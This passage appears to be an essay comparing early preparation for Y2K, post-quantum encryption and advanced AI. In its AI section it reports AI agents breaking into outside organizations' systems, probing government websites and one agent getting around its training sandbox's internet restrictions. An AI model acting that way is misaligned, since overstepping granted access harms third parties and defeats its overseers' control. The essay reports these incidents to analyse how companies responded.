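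Programmers kept writing new software with two-digit years, even though four-digit years would have cost very little, and each such program added to the eventual repairs. The late rush to make these repairs also made programmers who knew the old languages scarce and expensive. A better plan would have been to use four-digit years in new software from the 1970s and leave most of the repairs for the 1990s.

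The year 2000 computer fault was real. In Sheffield, England, it caused a hospital laboratory to miscalculate the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. But little went wrong on January 1, 2000, so many people concluded that the danger had been a hoax. Critics pointed out that countries such as Italy had spent much less and also had few failures. That is fair evidence that some of the money was wasted, though it is weaker than it looks because those countries depended less on old custom-made software and could use products that American and British firms had already fixed.

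People disagreed about how bad the year 2000 computer failures would be, but not about when they would happen. The certain date did not make organizations start early, but they had no excuse for missing it, and nearly all of the US government's important systems were ready in time.

### Codes that a quantum computer could break

The move to quantum-safe encryption is the clearest case of large organizations preparing for a technology whose arrival is uncertain. In *Yikes, Encryption’s Y2K Moment is Coming Years Early* (2026), the digital rights group EFF compares this move with preparation for the Y2K problem but calls the analogy imperfect. The biggest difference is that nobody knows when quantum computers will be able to break current encryption.

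US agencies began preparing for quantum computers that could break encryption when such machines still looked distant. In 2015 Mosca, who devised an inequality for working out when organizations should act, estimated a one in seven chance of such a computer by 2026 and a one in two chance by 2031. The National Security Agency announced the same year that it would move to quantum-resistant encryption, but gave no date. NIST started a public competition for new encryption methods in 2016 and published the first standards in 2024. If it had started in 2024 and taken as long, the standards would not have been ready until 2032.

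Shaw used estimates from Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, the latest in a series of expert surveys. The experts' estimates have been rising. On the cautious reading, the chance of a code-breaking machine within 15 years was about 33% in Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023* and 51% in the 2025 report.

The *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, dated March 9, 2026, was soon out of date. On March 25 Google set a 2029 target for moving its own systems to post-quantum cryptography (SiliconANGLE, *Google sets 2029 timeline for post-quantum cryptography migration*, 2026). Within a week, its researchers warned that breaking elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and much else, may take fewer resources than many people had thought (Bloomberg Law, *Google Paper Warns Crypto on Quantum Risk Ahead of 2029 Timeline*, 2026). The research company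 Oratomic announced a separate advance. In April the internet company Cloudflare moved its own target to 2029, citing both results.

In June 2026 President Trump signed an order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, that replaced planning goals with deadlines for the most sensitive civilian systems. In 2024 NIST had proposed discouraging the use of older cryptography from 2030 and ending it by 2035. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre calls the dates in its *Timelines for migration to post-quantum cryptography* "indicative".

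| Who must change | What they must change | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Google and Cloudflare | Their own systems, by their own choice | 2029 |
| US civilian agencies | Encryption on their most sensitive systems | End of 2030 |
| US federal contractors, under a planned rule | Products and systems covered by the new standards | End of 2030 |
| US civilian agencies | Digital signatures on the same systems | End of 2031 |
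| US national security systems | Separate program run by the National Security Agency | 2030 to 2033 |
| British organizations | High-priority systems, then everything | 2031, then 2035 |

The American deadlines fall well before the date by which experts think the machine is more likely than not to exist. Officials are therefore preparing for an early arrival, which Ord recommends and McCluskey's newcomers failed to do.

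One reason to prepare early for quantum computers is that adversaries can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later, so part of the loss is already happening whatever the arrival date. Recording doesn't help someone forge a digital signature, because that requires a working quantum computer at the time. A company that spends money to replace its signatures quickly therefore shows that it takes an early arrival seriously. Cloudflare inferred from Google's decision to put signatures first that Google was worried a quantum computer could arrive as soon as 2030.

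Second, a few companies can act for everyone. Goldberg and Voci report in *The White House's post-quantum executive order is an important milestone* that over two-thirds of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare already has quantum-safe encryption. Most of the people behind that traffic have never thought about when quantum computers will arrive. Engineers at browser makers and network companies changed the software for them.

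It won't be clear whether the effort has helped until someone builds the machine. Goldberg and Voci, who work for Cloudflare and so have a commercial interest in the change, also warn that the order never defines what it means to "transition" a system. An agency could add the new codes, leave the old ones switched on and report that it had finished. An attacker could then force a connection to use the old codes. They note that an outdated security protocol stayed enabled on servers for years after 2014 for compatibility, and attackers exploited it in this way.

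Even so, the spring of 2026 is the best example so far of a shorter timeline leading to faster preparation. New research appeared, specialists expected the machine sooner, and within three months two large companies and a government had set earlier dates. All of them already had expert staff, and the standards had been ready for more than a year.

### Overpopulation on Mars

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu, said that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. Stuart Russell answered that a better comparison was a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. He also argued that the time to start depends on how long a solution takes, and that nobody would wait until year 49 to start work on stopping an asteroid due to hit Earth in fifty years.

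Ng and Russell could have agreed on when AGI would arrive and still disagreed about whether to prepare early. In their comparisons, Ng assumed there would be time to deal with the problem once it appeared, while Russell assumed that people were already working toward the dangerous situation and that making AGI safe would take a long time. Ng's best argument was that nobody in 2015 could tell what the systems would look like, which is also why Ord expected much of the specialized work of that time to have little value. Ng treated this uncertainty as a reason to do no early work, but it is better seen as a reason to choose that work carefully.

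By 2026 leading developers were treating the problem as a present one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Anthropic's Dario Amodei based his argument on the speed of progress, writing that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones, was starting to happen across the industry. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators without waiting for others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

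Both companies had already stopped some of their work, and they had done so after things went wrong:

- Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had broken into three outside organizations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it reported that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.
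- OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and held back its largest planned training run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).
- On September 20 an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused all other training of its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported. The Associated Press connected the pause instead with agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

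OpenAI has promised to resume only when it is confident in additional safeguards, and it had not announced resuming by October 7. The September incident suggests that the safeguards it added in August were not enough.

Companies sacrificed more in response to the incidents than in response to the argument about speed. A company that lets evaluators into the building gives up some privacy and staff time, while one that pauses training can lose its lead over competitors. The two causes are hard to separate completely, because only very capable agents could have carried out these break-ins. OpenAI also restricted some internal work on Astra in August because it could not rule out that the model had reached the highest level of cyber risk in the company's safety rules. It based that decision on a measurement of what the model could do, not on an accident or a forecast.

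In 1974, the biologists in every laboratory stopped at the same time, before anyone had been hurt, whereas the AI companies stopped after their systems had broken into other organizations' computers, and each company decided for itself when to start again.

### What the cases have in common

In every case, somebody could identify who had to act and tell them what to do first. The cases differ more in whether anyone knew how long the work would take and whether anyone could impose a deadline.

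| Case | Who had to act | First step | Lead time | Who could set a deadline or a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain reaction | A few physics laboratories | Delay publication | Almost none | Nobody in 1939; journal editors in 1940 |
| Recombinant DNA | Molecular biologists | Stop certain experiments | Almost none | The main funder of research |
| Year 2000 | Owners of computers | Find and repair dates in software | A few years | The calendar, then governments |
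| Quantum-safe codes | Agencies, software makers and network companies | Switch to the new standards | Five to ten years after the standards exist | Governments and large companies |
| Advanced AI | A few AI companies | Pause risky training and add controls | Unknown | Nobody so far |

The accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed on September 29 is the closest that governments and companies have come to a common rule on AI. It covers internal controls and outside auditors but has no legal force.

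A more serious gap is that nobody knows how long preparing for AGI would take. An official can work backward from 2035 to decide when agencies must replace their encryption, because engineers know roughly how long that takes. A company can pause for two weeks to repair a leak in its network restrictions, but there is no agreed estimate of how long it would take to make a system much smarter than its designers reliably safe. Without that estimate, people would not know when to start even if they knew when AGI would arrive.

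Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* identifies a similar list of conditions from a different set of examples, six cases in which private groups restrained a technology themselves, including Szilard's and Asilomar. Such efforts seemed more likely when the risk was salient, the field was small, the government might otherwise step in, and journals, large companies or respected scientists supported them. The list does not include a near date, although nearness can make a risk salient.

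These cases cannot show how often people prepare early, because people became interested in them precisely because somebody did. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls cases like its own rare. Successful cases alone also cannot show what causes success, because the failures may share the same features. Suppose that 20 of 100 serious warnings led to early preparation, and that an authority that could set a deadline was involved in 18 of those 20 and in 72 of the 80 neglected warnings. The share would be 90% in both groups, so having such an authority would have made no difference, though it would look essential to someone who studied only the 20 successes.

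Network operators largely failed to prepare for the shortage of internet addresses, although they knew what to do and roughly how long they had. Every device on the internet needs a numerical address, and the original system allows only about 4.3 billion. Engineers saw in the early 1990s that addresses would run out, and they published a replacement system in 1995. But when the central supply ran out in February 2011, fewer than 1% of Google's users were connecting through the new system. No authority could set a deadline for the whole internet, and an operator who switched early paid the full cost but gained little until others switched too. Operators coped with the shortage by having many devices share one address.
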